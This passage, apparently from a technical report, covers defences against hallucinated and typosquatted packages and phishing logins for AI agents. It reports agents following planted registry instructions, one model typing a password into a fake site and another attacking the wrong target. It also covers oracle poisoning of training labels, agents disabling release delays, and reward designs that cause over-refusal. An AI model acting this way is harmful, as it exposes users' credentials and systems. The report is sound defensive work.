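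Catching more hostile packages would hardly help, because even if a check caught all 100, less than 5% of its warnings would be correct. For half of the warnings to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 2% to about 0.095%, or one legitimate package in 1,050.

None of the benchmarks could confirm a false alarm rate as low as 0.095%. An agent that raised no false alarms on ScamWorld's 53 legitimate sites could still have a true rate of almost 7%, by the method Churilov used for registered names. Lowering that upper limit to 0.095% would take about 4,000 legitimate cases with no false alarms.

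A second check on the flagged packages could help. If it were as accurate as the first check and made independent mistakes, about 90 hostile and 40 legitimate packages would still be flagged, so 69% of the final warnings would be right. But two checks often make the same mistakes. For example, both tend to flag a genuine package that is new and has few downloads and an odd name.

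## Trials of training and decoding methods

A check before each install has to cover every name an agent writes. Researchers have also tried to make models write fewer bad names, by retraining them or restricting the words they can output. Most of these trials count invented names, because a program can label each one automatically by looking it up in the registry. But the lookup shows only whether a package exists, which limits nearly every method below.

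### Retrieval, self-checking and fine-tuning

In a 2024 study, Spracklen and colleagues tried three remedies on two small open models, DeepSeek Coder 6.7B and CodeLlama 7B. DeepSeek Coder had been one of the better models in their main experiment, and CodeLlama one of the worst.

The first remedy was retrieval, which adds relevant facts to the prompt before the model answers. The researchers used Llama 2 to generate questions that each of the 20,000 most popular PyPI packages could help with, producing 65,000 statements linking a package to a question. For each programming request, a search added the five closest statements to the prompt. For self-checking, the researchers asked the model whether each package it had named was valid, and had it answer again without the ones it rejected, up to five times. For fine-tuning, they trained the models further on 560,000 earlier answers with the invented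 names removed.

| Remedy | DeepSeek Coder, % invented | CodeLlama, % invented |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.14 | 26.28 |
| Retrieval | 12.24 | 13.40 |
| Self-checking | 13.04 | 25.51 |
| Fine-tuning | 2.66 | 10.27 |
| All three | 2.40 | 9.32 |

Self-checking barely helped CodeLlama because it classified nearly every name as valid. Fine-tuning worked best, but it made the models worse at programming. On HumanEval, a standard set of short programming problems, the share of problems DeepSeek Coder solved on the first attempt fell from 51.4% to 25.3%, and CodeLlama's share fell from 19.6% to 16.4%. *PackMonitor* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger drop for the fine-tuned CodeLlama, from 18.3% to 4.3%. It also reports that both fine-tuned models often failed to follow instructions about answer format.

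Spracklen and colleagues rejected the simpler remedy of deleting any name that isn't on the registry's list, because an attacker can add an invented name to the list by publishing a package under it.

### Adaptive unlearning

Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Ghostbusters*, tried to get the benefit of fine-tuning without the damage. Their method, adaptive unlearning, has the model answer a programming request and name the packages its answer needs, then looks up each name in a saved copy of the PyPI index. Training makes the names in the index more likely and the missing ones less likely, while keeping the rest of the text close to what the model wrote before. The model's programming got much worse in an early version without this constraint.

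The quantity that training minimises is a weighted sum:

$$L = 1.00\,L_{\text{real}} + 1.25\,L_{\text{invented}} + 1.00\,L_{\text{other}}$$

The first and last terms are the ordinary training loss, which falls as the model becomes more likely to write the given text. The middle term works in the opposite direction. If $r$ is the logarithm of how likely the model now is to write an invented name, relative to the original model, then

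$$L_{\text{invented}} = -\log \sigma(-\beta r), \qquad \frac{dL_{\text{invented}}}{dr} = \beta\,\sigma(\beta r)$$

where $\sigma$ is a function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and $\beta$ sets the strength. As the name becomes rarer, $r$ falls and the slope approaches zero, so training stops pushing once the name has almost gone. Cruder methods keep pushing and can wreck the model.

The model trains several times on each batch of answers before it writes new ones. When a prompt stops producing invented names, or after five batches, the model rewords the prompt and the loop continues. Without rewording, the rate of invented names on the test prompts stayed at 10.7%, but with six rewordings per prompt it fell to 3.9%.

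The main trial used two DeepSeek Coder models, with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters. The coding score is an average over four sets of programming problems.

| Method | 7B, % invented | 7B, coding score | 16B, % invented | 16B, coding score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.23 | 66.98 | 27.75 | 77.40 |
| Gradient ascent (plain suppression) | 7.20 | 66.95 | 13.75 | 77.35 |
| Only raising real names | 12.06 | 68.12 | 24.08 | 63.95 |
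| Only lowering invented names | 12.42 | 68.70 | 7.11 | 61.97 |
| Adaptive unlearning | 2.56 | 68.57 | 6.13 | 73.17 |

Adaptive unlearning cut the rate of invented package names by 88% on the smaller model and 78% on the larger one. The smaller model's coding test scores did not drop, but the larger model's fell by about four points. Plain suppression halved the larger model's invented names without lowering its coding scores, so a developer who cares most about code quality might prefer it.

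The trial trained on 20 prompts that reliably produced invented package names and tested on 40 "held-out" prompts that were rewordings of those 20, so it doesn't show that the improvement carries over to new tasks. The change was also less confined to package names than the paper suggests. On the 7B model, ordinary code shifted very little, but general instruction-following shifted about 70% as much as package recommendations.

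In one of the paper's examples, a request about a web framework, training pushed the probabilities of two invented package names towards zero and raised those of the real packages uvicorn and wsgiref to near certainty. Python already includes wsgiref, so nobody needs to install it, but training rewarded it because the registry label only records whether a name is on PyPI.

### How an attacker reverses the label

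Training uses the registry as an oracle, meaning that it treats every lookup result as correct. In oracle poisoning, an attacker registers an invented name before the researchers copy the index. The lookup then labels the name real, which moves it from $L_{\text{invented}}$ to $L_{\text{real}}$, so training makes the model more likely to recommend the attacker's package instead of less. The results would not reveal this, because the evaluation uses the same index and would count the malicious name as a correct answer.

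Such registrations are rare, since people had registered only about 1% of the names in Churilov's check within six months. But an attacker can pick the names that a model repeats most, and those names would also appear most often in training. Spracklen and colleagues recommend auditing the copy of the index for hostile registrations first. This is sensible, but it requires somebody to recognise the malicious packages, which is the original problem.

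An easier partial defence is to use dates. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing*, count a package as real only if it had a release on PyPI before the model's training data ended, so a name that an attacker registers later still counts as invented. Training with this rule also makes the model avoid genuine packages that are newer than its training data. The rule fails if the attacker registered the name earlier, perhaps because an older model had invented it.

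### Editing a small part of the model

Liu and colleagues tested a method called BOUND with this rule. It changes much less of the model than fine-tuning does. BOUND finds the five weight matrices that most affect the model's preference for invented names over real ones and attaches a small trainable adapter to each. The other parameters stay fixed. Training on 50 prompts takes under two minutes.

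The trial used three models with about seven or eight billion parameters, and only prompts that made a model invent a name in more than half of its answers. The models were tested on different prompts of this kind, which is a stricter test than rewording the training prompts. Invented names fell from 44.2% to 15.3% of those recommended, a reduction of 65%. First-attempt scores on HumanEval changed by less than 1.5 points.

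Editing the models cut the rate of invented names by 34% when they wrote `pip install` commands, but by only 12.8% when they wrote programs. Liu and colleagues suggest that programs are harder because the invented names come in through import statements. Their measurement may also have contributed to the smaller drop. They asked the unedited model to translate each imported module into a package name, and it could have invented some names itself.

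Some of the rival methods eliminated invented package names in a useless way. On Llama 3.1, for example, ordinary fine-tuning removed them from the install commands because the model stopped naming packages. Liu and colleagues caught this by also reporting how many answers contained at least one real package, and any such trial should include that check.

### PackMonitor's restricted choice of words

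Retraining makes a language model less likely to invent a package name. Without any retraining, PackMonitor makes invented names impossible in one narrow setting. It works on the scores that the model gives to every token in its vocabulary before picking the next one.

1. Before the model runs, the software compiles an approved list of packages into an automaton, a map of which characters can follow which in a listed name.
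2. While the model writes, a parser tracks whether the text is prose, ordinary code or a `pip install` line inside a code block. It leaves prose and ordinary code alone.
3. After `pip install`, the software works out which tokens would keep the letters written so far on course towards a listed name.
4. It sets the score of every other token to minus infinity, and the model chooses from what remains.
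5. It lets the model end the name with a space or a line break only when the letters spell a complete listed name. If the command continues, the process starts again for the next name.

If $\ell_v$ is the model's score for token $v$ and $A$ is the set of permitted tokens, the new probability is

$$P(v)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{e^{\ell_v}}{\sum_{u\in A}e^{\ell_u}} & \text{if } v\in A\\[2ex] 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

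Suppose the list contains only requests, requests-oauthlib and rich. Once the model has written "requests", it can end the name there or continue towards "-oauthlib". It can't write requests-html because the package isn't on the list, even though it exists on PyPI.

Liu and colleagues tested PackMonitor on five open models with seven or eight billion parameters, using a program that kept generating new requests to provoke mistakes. Without it, 3.25% to 8.39% of the packages the models recommended did not exist, and PackMonitor reduced this to zero for every model. Answers took 7% to 28% longer. The paper's introduction gives the delay as 0.05 to 0.3 seconds, but its timings show 0.58 seconds for CodeLlama. Keeping the delay short depends on compiling the list of package names into an automaton in advance, since this takes 4.4 seconds for 700,000 names, while loading a saved automaton takes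 less than a tenth of a second.

PackMonitor didn't change HumanEval scores. This was expected, because the problems require a short function and give the model no reason to write an install command, so PackMonitor never activates.

### What "zero hallucinations" guarantees

The method guarantees that every complete package name the model writes after a recognised `pip install` in a code block of a chat answer is on the approved list. The guarantee doesn't cover import statements, dependency files or the commands in a container's build file, and the trial didn't include coding agents. A package on the list can still be wrong for the job or incompatible with the rest of the program.

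The guarantee also doesn't cover malicious packages. The trial's approved list contained all 706,618 names on PyPI, with no attempt to select the trustworthy ones. Anyone can publish a package there, so an attacker's package name, including a typosquat, becomes a permitted answer the next time somebody refreshes the list. Leaving the list unrefreshed would keep out new malicious packages, but it would also block every new legitimate one.

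PackMonitor could steer a model towards a bad package. When the model starts to write an invented name, the software lets it continue as long as the letters so far match the start of a listed name, then forces it to finish one of the matching names. If the only match is an obscure package or an attacker's lookalike, the model will write that. Liu and colleagues didn't measure how often the substitutes suited the task. With PackMonitor, the number of packages CodeLlama recommended rose from 1,004 to 1,514, though the paper describes the numbers with and without PackMonitor as comparable.

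The method can also use a short list of reviewed packages, which would give much better protection but block more requests and force more substitutions. PackMonitor also needs access to the model's scores, so a developer who uses a commercial model over the internet would have to rely on the company to install it. *YUL* describes a tool that works from outside the model. It stops an agent from saving a dependency file that lists a non-existent package and prompts the agent to choose a real one. Its 720-run trial measured outdated versions rather than invented names, so it provides no comparable rate.

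### A detector that reports probabilities

Hillah and colleagues built a detector for invented package names that someone has already registered, which an existence check misses. It estimates the probability that each suspicious import is invented or attacker-registered, so each company can decide when to block a package and when to ask a person to review it.

Each rule in the detector starts with a Beta distribution, which acts like a record of imaginary past cases. For a name missing from PyPI, the record is 98 correct alarms and two false ones, a probability of 98%. For a package registered in the last 180 days with no named author, it is three correct and seven false, or 30%. Hillah and colleagues chose the second record by judgement, not measurement. After $s$ real correct alarms and $f$ false ones, a rule that started with $\alpha$ and $\beta$ gives the probability

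$$\frac{\alpha+s}{\alpha+\beta+s+f}.$$

Twenty false alarms in a row would lower the 30% rule to $3/30$, or 10%. The rule for missing names would fall only to 82%, because its imaginary record is ten times as long.

The trial covered 1,734 programs that six models wrote from 289 prompts. By the study's own labels, 244 programs contained an invented import. All of these came from the 100 prompts designed to provoke mistakes, many of which asked for an obscure or made-up library by name. With only the registry rules, the detector flagged 225 programs, about 215 of them correctly, and missed 29. With the rules about new packages added, it flagged ten more programs, none of which were among the 29 it had missed.

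The ten extra flags came from two packages that exist on PyPI. The study counted all ten as false alarms because its labels came from a registry lookup, though nobody established whether either package was malicious. At 30% each, both would also pass a gate that blocks anything above 50%.

A detector is well calibrated if its alarms at a given probability are right about that often. The usual summary is the average gap between stated probability and actual accuracy, weighted by the number of alarms. The gap was 0.016 with the registry rules alone and 0.029 with the extra rules. Most of the increase comes from the ten extra flags:

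$$\frac{225}{235}\times 0.016+\frac{10}{235}\times 0.30\approx 0.028$$

These gaps are small, but they mostly show that one registry lookup agrees with another. The 30% figure is the one that matters against an attacker, and ten flags on two packages that may or may not be malicious can't test it. A test would need a set of new packages that someone had inspected and labelled as harmless or malicious.

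### An agent that tries again

*Names Can Hurt* describes an agent for people who run models on their own computers. Llama 3.1 8B writes a program. A detector then looks up the program's packages on PyPI and passes those that exist to a classifier. If the detector flags a name, the model tries again at a higher temperature. If that fails, the larger Llama 3.3 70B writes the program instead.

Of 300 test prompts, 186 produced code with no flagged names on the first attempt. The retry fixed 28 more and the larger model another 14, bringing the total without flagged names to 228 (76%). The larger model failed on 71 of the 85 cases passed to it, often by inventing the same names. The paper attributes these failures to the models' shared training and suggests using a fallback model from a different family, but didn't test one. Raising the temperature may not have helped either, because the 2024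 study found that models invent more names at higher temperatures.

"Clean" means only that the agent's own detector raised no flag. The paper doesn't report whether the programs worked, how much time the retries added, or how often malicious packages got through. It also doesn't check whether the classifier's probabilities are well calibrated. A hand-written rule flags a package only if it has neither a listed maintainer nor a GitHub link. The rule had an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.99, compared with 0.98 for the classifier. Those scores are based on two to 12 invented names per model. An attacker could get past the rule by adding a GitHub link, but the paper didn't test that.

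### Why fewer inventions don't stop lookalikes

Claude Opus 4.8 once installed tdqm, a registered misspelling of tqdm, because its user had typed it. None of the methods above would reliably have prevented this. Adaptive unlearning would label tdqm as real and, if the model wrote it during training, make the model more likely to write it again. PackMonitor would permit it. The Bayesian detector searches for similar real names only when the name it is checking is missing from PyPI. Its rules for new packages would help only if tdqm had appeared within the last 180 days.

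The training methods also target a different decision, because they change which names a model generates when somebody describes a task. When an agent instead copies a name from a user's message or a README file, accurate copying is usually what the user wants. To reject a lookalike, the agent has to compare the name with the package the user probably meant, look for evidence about who publishes it, and be willing to stop. Training could eliminate a model's invented names without making it any better at this.

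Some models already show a little of this behaviour. When prompts in *Names Can Hurt* asked for ten made-up packages by name, Llama 3.1 8B replaced six of them with real ones. But a wrong name that looks familiar is harder to recognise than an unfamiliar one.

### Training an agent to check

Most published results on vigilance come from instructions rather than training. Bagmar and Saraf report that a short security prompt, combined with a program that verifies names, sources and versions before an install, closes most of the gap between what agents can recognise and what they stop. On 1Password's SCAM benchmark, a page of security advice eliminated nearly all critical failures. These experiments do not change the model's parameters, so the effect lasts only while the advice is in the prompt. Welch trained a model to spot typosquatted domains, but it classifies domains it is given, whereas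 an agent in the middle of a task has to realise by itself that a name needs checking.

None of these trials rewarded an agent for checking. One could try this with reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. One possible design would give the agent ordinary programming tasks on a private copy of a registry, where each hostile package has an equally unfamiliar legitimate counterpart. The two should differ only in facts the agent could look up, such as who publishes the package or whether the real project's website links to it.

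Rewarding the lookup itself would be a mistake, because the agent could earn the reward by running a search and ignoring the result. Even a sincere check can fail to change what the agent does, as when Claude Opus 4.7 saw a company's registration record and went on attacking the wrong target. It would be safer to reward the outcome and let the agent discover which checks help. There is some reason to expect that it would discover them, since agents in Spira and colleagues' experiments usually found the right project when they searched and almost never when they didn't.

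The size of the penalties determines how suspicious the agent becomes. Suppose it earns 1 point for installing a legitimate package, loses $c$ points for refusing one, loses $L$ points for installing a hostile one, and gets nothing for refusing a hostile one. If $q$ is the probability that the package is hostile, refusing scores better when

$$-c(1-q) > (1-q) - Lq, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \frac{q}{1-q} > \frac{1+c}{L}.$$

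With $c=1$ and $L=18$, the agent should refuse once the probability that a package is hostile exceeds 10%. Without the penalty for needless refusal, that threshold would be about 5%.

The mix of training cases matters as much as the penalties. If half of the practice packages are hostile, the prior odds of an attack are 1 to 1, and the agent does best by refusing even when the evidence favours a package being legitimate by eight to one. If one package in 1,000 is hostile in real use, the prior odds are 1 to 999, and refusing makes sense only when the evidence favours an attack by at least 111 to one. An agent trained on equal numbers of hostile and legitimate packages could therefore score well in training but refuse far too often in real use. Developers could make most of the practice packages legitimate, or raise $c$ to compensate.

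A trial of a training method should test the agent on deceptions it didn't see in training. An agent trained on misspelt package names might learn to check only spelling, so the test should include correctly spelt names with an extra word, names of private packages that someone has published on a public registry, and lookalike login pages.

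## Checks before an install or a login

Training may eventually teach agents to check names by themselves. Until then, developers can put the checks into an agent's instructions or into the software that runs its commands. The usual recommendation, confirming that a package exists before installing it, fails even when nobody is attacking.

### The wrong tabula

Suppose a user asks a coding agent for a Python program that extracts tables from PDF files. Tabula-py is a popular package for this, but the agent may write `pip install tabula` instead. Schipper (2026), in *Slopsquatting: checking that the package exists is not a defence*, looked up "tabula" on PyPI and found a real package that lays out plain-text tables. It has nothing to do with PDFs, and its last release was in November 2012.

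The package would pass an existence check, a scan for known malware and a rule against new packages. The agent would probably notice the mistake when its program failed, but by then it would have run a stranger's code. The name haystack causes the same problem. On PyPI, it belongs to a tool that searches a program's memory for data structures, but most people who ask an agent for Haystack want haystack-ai, a framework for building applications with language models.

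An existence check also raises false alarms. Schipper collected all 121 install commands that coding agents on one computer had proposed in August 2026, which contained 34 different package names. Only one name was missing from the registries, and it belonged to Schipper's own unpublished program. An early version of the collecting script also mistook the words "installation", "both" and "binaries" for package names, and the check passed all three because packages with those names exist. The check therefore made both kinds of error, though the sample is tiny.

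The classifier in *Names Can Hurt* flagged tabula, but with only a 57% probability that the package was fake. About 82% of the classifier's signal came from the number of maintainers and whether the package had a GitHub link. Neither shows what a package does, so a well-maintained package for the wrong purpose would probably pass.

### Before installing a package

A better procedure begins by asking whether the agent needs a new package at all.

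1. Use what the project already has, including the language's standard library.
2. If that isn't enough, take the package name from the maintainer's own website or code repository, not from memory.
3. Compare those pages with the registry's record. The publisher, repository, age and purpose should all fit.
4. Fix the exact version and record the file's hash.
5. Install the package in a sandbox, with install scripts off and no passwords or access keys within reach.
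6. If any step fails or the result is unclear, stop and ask the user before installing.

For the PDF request, the agent should first check the project's list of dependencies. If the project already uses pdfplumber, another library that can extract tables from PDFs, the agent doesn't need to install anything. For most tasks, the check should end here, since Twist and Zhang found that agents rarely add new dependencies.

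Otherwise, the agent looks for the maintainer's pages. The code for tabula-py is in the GitHub repository chezou/tabula-py, which describes it as a wrapper for tabula-java, a Java program that extracts tables. A search engine could return a fake repository, so a link from tabula-java's pages would be better evidence than a high search ranking. A maintainer's pages can also contain mistakes, as the faulty llms.txt files did, so the agent still needs to check the registry.

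The registry's record for tabula-py fits the request. According to Ecosyste.ms' *tabula-py*, the package reads tables from PDFs, had existed for more than eight years by April 2025, and had 633,319 downloads in the preceding month. For tabula, the agent would find a package with a different purpose and no release since 2012.

Before installing a package, an agent should check that the package names the expected repository as its source and that the repository's instructions name the package. deps.dev's *chezou/tabula-py* shows that tabula-py is the only PyPI package that names this repository as its source. But publishers write that information themselves, so a lookalike could name the same repository and appear to share its 2,000 stars. It is harder for an attacker to change the genuine repository's instructions to name the lookalike. Checking both matters for tabula-py because someone published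 malware on PyPI under a near-copy of its name, as OSV's *MAL-2026-700* (2026) records.

PyPI Stats lists 2.10.0 as the latest version of tabula-py, with no known vulnerabilities. The agent can specify that version and use pip's hash-checking mode, which refuses any file whose hash differs from the recorded one. The agent should also record the versions and hashes of the packages that tabula-py depends on. If the agent chose the wrong package when it recorded the hash, pip will still accept that package.

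A version number used to be a weaker guarantee of a release's contents on PyPI, because anyone who stole a maintainer's credentials could add a malicious file to an old release. Trent (2026), in *npm, PyPI, and Registry Changes You Should Actually Use in 2026*, reports that since July 2026 PyPI has rejected new files for releases more than 14 days old. The rule affects few legitimate publishers, since only 56 of the 15,000 most popular packages had added a file for Python 3.14 to a release that old.

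When installing the package, the agent can set pip to accept only wheels, so that no build program runs. The package's code will still run when the program imports it, so the sandbox should hold the project and a sample PDF, not the user's whole home folder. Tabula-py also needs Java, which the agent will have to check too if it isn't already on the computer.

Access keys are at particular risk. The Hacker News' *Shai-Hulud's Reach Just Grew to 469 Credential Locations. Here's What That Means* (2026) reports that Shai-Hulud, malware that spreads through packages, now searches 469 places for credentials, including the settings of AI tools. Okta's *The s1ngularity attack* reports that in an earlier attack on users of the npm package nx, an install script looked for command-line agents, such as Claude and Gemini, already on the computer.

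Uninstalling a bad package may not repair the damage. AppSec Santa (2026) describes a worm that added itself to Claude Code's startup commands and to editor settings, where it survived the package's removal. The worm deleted the victim's home folder if the victim revoked a stolen access token before removing the worm. An agent that discovers its mistake after installing should therefore stop and report it instead of attempting a cleanup.

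### Before typing a password

The login procedure is shorter because the agent can usually compare the address with a known one.

1. Start from an address that the user or the user's organisation has supplied, such as a bookmark, and not from a link in a message.
2. Compare the page's registered domain with the stored one, and check that the connection is encrypted.
3. Let a password manager fill in the password, or use a passkey, so that software enforces the match.
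4. After a mismatch, don't type anything secret. Tell the user.

The registered domain is the name somebody registers plus its public ending, such as .com or .co.uk. Suppose a user banks at northbank.example and gets an email asking them to confirm a payment at login-northbank.example.

| Address | Registered domain | Belongs to the bank? |
|---|---|---|
| northbank.example | northbank.example | Yes |
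| login.northbank.example | northbank.example | Yes |
| login-northbank.example | login-northbank.example | Not shown |
| northbank.example.payments.example | payments.example | Not shown |

The second and third addresses differ only in whether a dot or a hyphen follows "login". The dot makes "login" a subdomain, which only the bank can create, while the hyphen makes it part of a different domain name that anyone could have registered. The bank might own that name too, but the agent doesn't need to find out, because it can open the stored address and look for the payment there.

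An ordinary program should make this comparison using a list of public endings such as .co.uk. Without the list, a program that kept only the last two parts of every address would treat all British companies with that ending as one. Sites that host other people's pages need a stricter test. The fake Wells Fargo page on Google Sites, for instance, had google.com as its registered domain, so a Google password should go only to Google's exact login address.

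Password managers check that a page's domain matches the saved one before they offer to fill in a form. This doesn't protect the user if the agent can read the password and type it elsewhere, as Claude Opus 4.6 did in 1Password's test. The manager should therefore fill in the form without showing the password to the model. If the manager offers no password on what looks like the right page, the agent should treat that as a warning rather than try to work around it.

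A passkey is a secret key that stays with the user's device or password manager and works only on the domain the user created it for. The browser checks the domain, and the site receives a signature that an attacker can't reuse. A one-time code is less safe because a fake site can ask for it and immediately pass it to the real site. In *Strengthening npm security* (2025), GitHub tells npm publishers to use passkeys for new two-factor set-ups and to consider replacing existing one-time codes. A passkey for npmjs.com would not have worked at npmjs.help, the fake site that fooled Josh Junon.

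Good experimental evidence supports supplying the correct domain, which reduced both leaks and false alarms in Ahmed and colleagues' tests. However, a domain match can't help a user who has no account yet, such as one buying from an unfamiliar shop, and a passkey doesn't stop an agent from typing a card number into a fake checkout.

Some mismatches are legitimate. Many employers send staff to another company's domain to log in, and banks sometimes move to new addresses. Organisations can give the agent these addresses in advance. Otherwise the user should confirm the new address from an independent source, such as a bank statement, because the sender of a suspicious message will claim the address is genuine whether or not it is.

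### What to tell the user

A question such as "This package may be unsafe. Continue?" gives the user nothing to judge. A useful warning comes before the risky action and explains what the user asked for, what the agent found and how the two differ. It also says what the agent has already done and offers a safe way to continue. For the PDF task, it could read:

> I haven't installed anything. The package "tabula" on PyPI formats plain text and was last updated in 2012. The tool for reading tables from PDFs is "tabula-py". I confirmed this in its repository. Should I install version 2.10.0 in a sandbox?

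And for the bank email:

> The link in this email goes to login-northbank.example, but your saved address for the bank is northbank.example. I haven't entered your password. I can open the saved address and check whether a payment is waiting.

Both warnings give a fact that the user can verify. They also make the safe option the easy one, which matters because people are unreliable reviewers. CERT.at (2025), Austria's computer emergency team, published an analyst's account of reviewing a suspicious PyPI package. The analyst immediately recognised the name as a typosquat but was still misled by preconceptions while examining the files. A user who sees only a package name and a "yes" button is in a much worse position to judge.

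### Names that registries block or reserve

PyPI bans near-copies of existing names, and npm lets only a prefix's owner publish packages under it. These rules block some lookalikes, but neither covers a plausible new name with an extra word.

Defenders can also register lookalikes before attackers do. IQT's *pypi-scan* mentions pypi-parker, a tool that registers an empty package under a name the defender chooses. PyPI removes empty placeholders, so this defence isn't dependable there. An agent that installs one of npm's harmless placeholders has still chosen the wrong package and shouldn't report success.

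A maintainer of the mathematics library SymPy couldn't tell from the registry whether PyPI had blocked the name of a lookalike package that was no longer there, and asked about it in the forum thread *Find out more information about a typosquatted package*. An agent can't tell either, so it should never treat a missing name as permanently safe.

### Release-age delays

A release-age delay blocks package versions published less than a set time ago, which gives scanners and registries time to find malware. Larson's *pip v26.1 adds support for “Relative Dependency Cooldowns”* (2026) states that registries detect and remove the vast majority of malicious uploads within hours. Nesbitt's *Package managers need to cool down* (2026) reports that several package managers added delays within six months.

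| Tool | Setting | What happens if nobody changes it |
|---|---|---|
| npm | `min-release-age`, in days | No delay |
| pnpm, an alternative to npm | `minimumReleaseAge`, in minutes | One-day delay |
| uv, an alternative to pip | `exclude-newer`, a date or duration | No delay |
| pip | `--uploaded-prior-to`, a date or duration | No delay |

An agent may use several of these tools, so a delay set in only one doesn't cover installs made with the others. pipx's *Dependency cooldown* explains how pipx, which installs Python programs, passes a single setting to both pip and uv.

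The main drawback of a delay is that it also holds back security fixes. According to npm's documentation, its automatic repair command may keep a vulnerable version because the fix is too new. The command then reports an error, and the user can exempt the package by name, but the exemption doesn't cover that package's dependencies. GitHub's update tool, Dependabot, has waited three days by default since July 2026, but Trent notes that it proposes security updates immediately.

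Error messages could also mislead an agent. JFrog's *Recently published NPM packages may be blocked for 24 hours* reproduces npm's message for a delayed version, which suggests that the requested version probably doesn't exist. According to the Python Developer Tooling Handbook's *How to protect against Python supply chain attacks with uv*, uv's errors don't mention the delay either. An agent might then try a different package name or turn off the delay. Developers should tell the agent about the delay and prevent it from changing the setting.

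Malware could still be discovered if every user waited before installing a package, because scanners install packages without waiting, as the rapid installs of Claude Mythos 5's package showed. But malware that does nothing harmful under inspection could go undetected for longer than a delay of a day or a week.

A delay also screens versions only by age, so it won't stop an agent from installing tabula, which is more than a decade old, or a lookalike that an attacker published last year.

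### Install scripts and private registries

npm version 12, released on 8 July 2026, blocks more than dependencies' install scripts. GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) explains that it also stops packages from automatically compiling code, and refuses dependencies that come from Git repositories or arbitrary web addresses. Developers approve exceptions in the project's `package.json` file. An agent that can edit this file could approve its own choice, so changes to the list need a separate reviewer.

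By default, npm skips an unapproved script and finishes the installation with a warning, which an agent could easily ignore. pnpm's *Mitigating supply chain attacks* describes a stricter default that makes the installation fail. Approval commands can also have bugs. In version 12.24.0, pnpm fixed a bug that gave a package every permission when the package had no request pending.

Private registries need settings that tie each package to its source. npm lets a company link its prefix to its private registry, and advises the company to own the same prefix on the public registry. pnpm can record the registry along with a package's name and version, so a package from another registry can't quietly replace it. These settings would address the dependency confusion that the packages named after T-Bank's software seem designed for.

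Some private registries can't apply a delay to every file, because older records lack an upload date. AWS advises customers to treat versions without one as unverifiable and decide whether to allow them.

An agent should also be unable to add a registry by itself, because a correct package name offers no protection if the agent installs the package from the wrong registry. In Bagmar and Saraf's tests, most agents used an untrusted registry when a project's setup files contained instructions to do so.

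### Network limits

Several coding agents can run in a sandbox that restricts network connections. In 2025, OpenAI's Codex had no internet access by default when running in the company's cloud, though users could allow specific domains. The sandbox in Anthropic's Claude Code allows connections to approved domains and prompts the user about new ones. Anthropic reported that sandboxing reduced permission requests by 84% in its own use.

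Such limits help after a bad install by stopping the package from sending stolen keys to an attacker's server. The protection is weaker if the approved domains include a site that accepts uploads, such as GitHub. The limits don't prevent the install itself, because the agent has to reach the registry and the malicious package comes from there. It is safer to download the packages with access only to the registry, then disconnect before running them. The PDF program would still work, since extracting a table from a local file needs no connection.

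The limit also has to exist in practice, which it did not in Anthropic's misconfigured security tests.

A browsing agent can't work offline, so its limits have to apply to particular sites or actions. For example, Perplexity has a setting that makes Comet ask the user before a login or purchase. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, introduced in 2025, lets the user take over the browser to enter a password. This hides the password from the model but not from a fake site, so the software should still check the domain before handing over control.

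### Malware under the correct name

An agent can identify the right package and still install malware. SafeDep's *Mini Shai-Hulud Strikes Again* (2026) describes an attack on @7nohe/openapi-react-query-codegen, a genuine npm package with 671,000 downloads a month. On 28 August 2026 an attacker published ten malicious versions of it, all with the correct name, prefix and repository.

The project used trusted publishing, in which npm accepts new versions from an automated release process on a site such as GitHub, so the maintainer needs no long-lived access key. A mistake in that process let a stranger's proposed code run with permission to publish, so the attacker could publish without stealing a password.

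The first of ten malicious versions appeared at 20:00 UTC, and a researcher raised the alarm 18 minutes later. All ten were gone by about 23:11. At the package's average rate, people would have downloaded it about 3,000 times in those three hours, though many would have received older, safe versions. A project that accepted any newer 3.x release could have received the malware, while one pinned to version 3.0.2 would not have. Waiting until a release was a day old before installing it would have blocked the malicious versions for the whole time they were available.

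SafeDep warns that one of the malware's two triggers runs even when install scripts are off, because it uses the step that compiles code. GitHub says npm 12 blocks that step by default. An up-to-date npm should therefore have stopped both triggers, unless somebody had approved the package.

The attack used the same tools as earlier Mini Shai-Hulud compromises, which hit packages from the software company SAP in April and 317 packages in May. On 1 June, attackers also put malicious code into 32 packages under Red Hat's official npm prefix, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Attackers Hijack Red Hat npm Scope to Steal Cloud Secrets*. OpenSourceMalware says the campaign spread to more than 80 packages within days and was the first confirmed use of Mini Shai-Hulud's published code.

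The malicious Red Hat packages passed every trust check and had valid provenance, a signed record of where a package was built. According to BoostSecurity's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch*, the attackers had taken over a maintainer's account and published through a counterfeit release process on a temporary copy of the code. Mascellino's *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (2026) describes a later campaign, in September, in which another compromised package had valid provenance.

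Provenance is still worth checking because it can expose a release that someone published from their own computer with a stolen key. pnpm can also refuse a version that has weaker evidence than earlier versions had. But provenance only shows which process published the package, not whether the right person controlled that process.

### The Trusted Publishing flaw

In 2026 Bloom Security found that trusted publishing could depend on an unclaimed name. Zorz (2026) explains in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* that npm identified a package's GitHub repository by its address, which is made up of the owner's name and the project's name. GitHub also gives each repository a permanent number, but npm didn't check it. If a maintainer renamed or deleted the repository, a stranger could create a new one at the old address and publish to the package.

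The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026) adds that the attack worked only if nobody had yet published a version to npm from that repository. After the first publication, npm used the permanent number. GitHub also refuses to release the old addresses of some popular repositories. Even with these limits, Bloom counted more than 1,500 exposed packages, with over ten million downloads in total. Bloom demonstrated the attack on its own package and doesn't know whether anyone has used it in a real attack.

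An agent would have had trouble noticing such a takeover, because the package name would have been correct and the malicious release would have had valid provenance from the repository address the maintainer had originally approved. Only the permanent number would have shown that the owner had changed.

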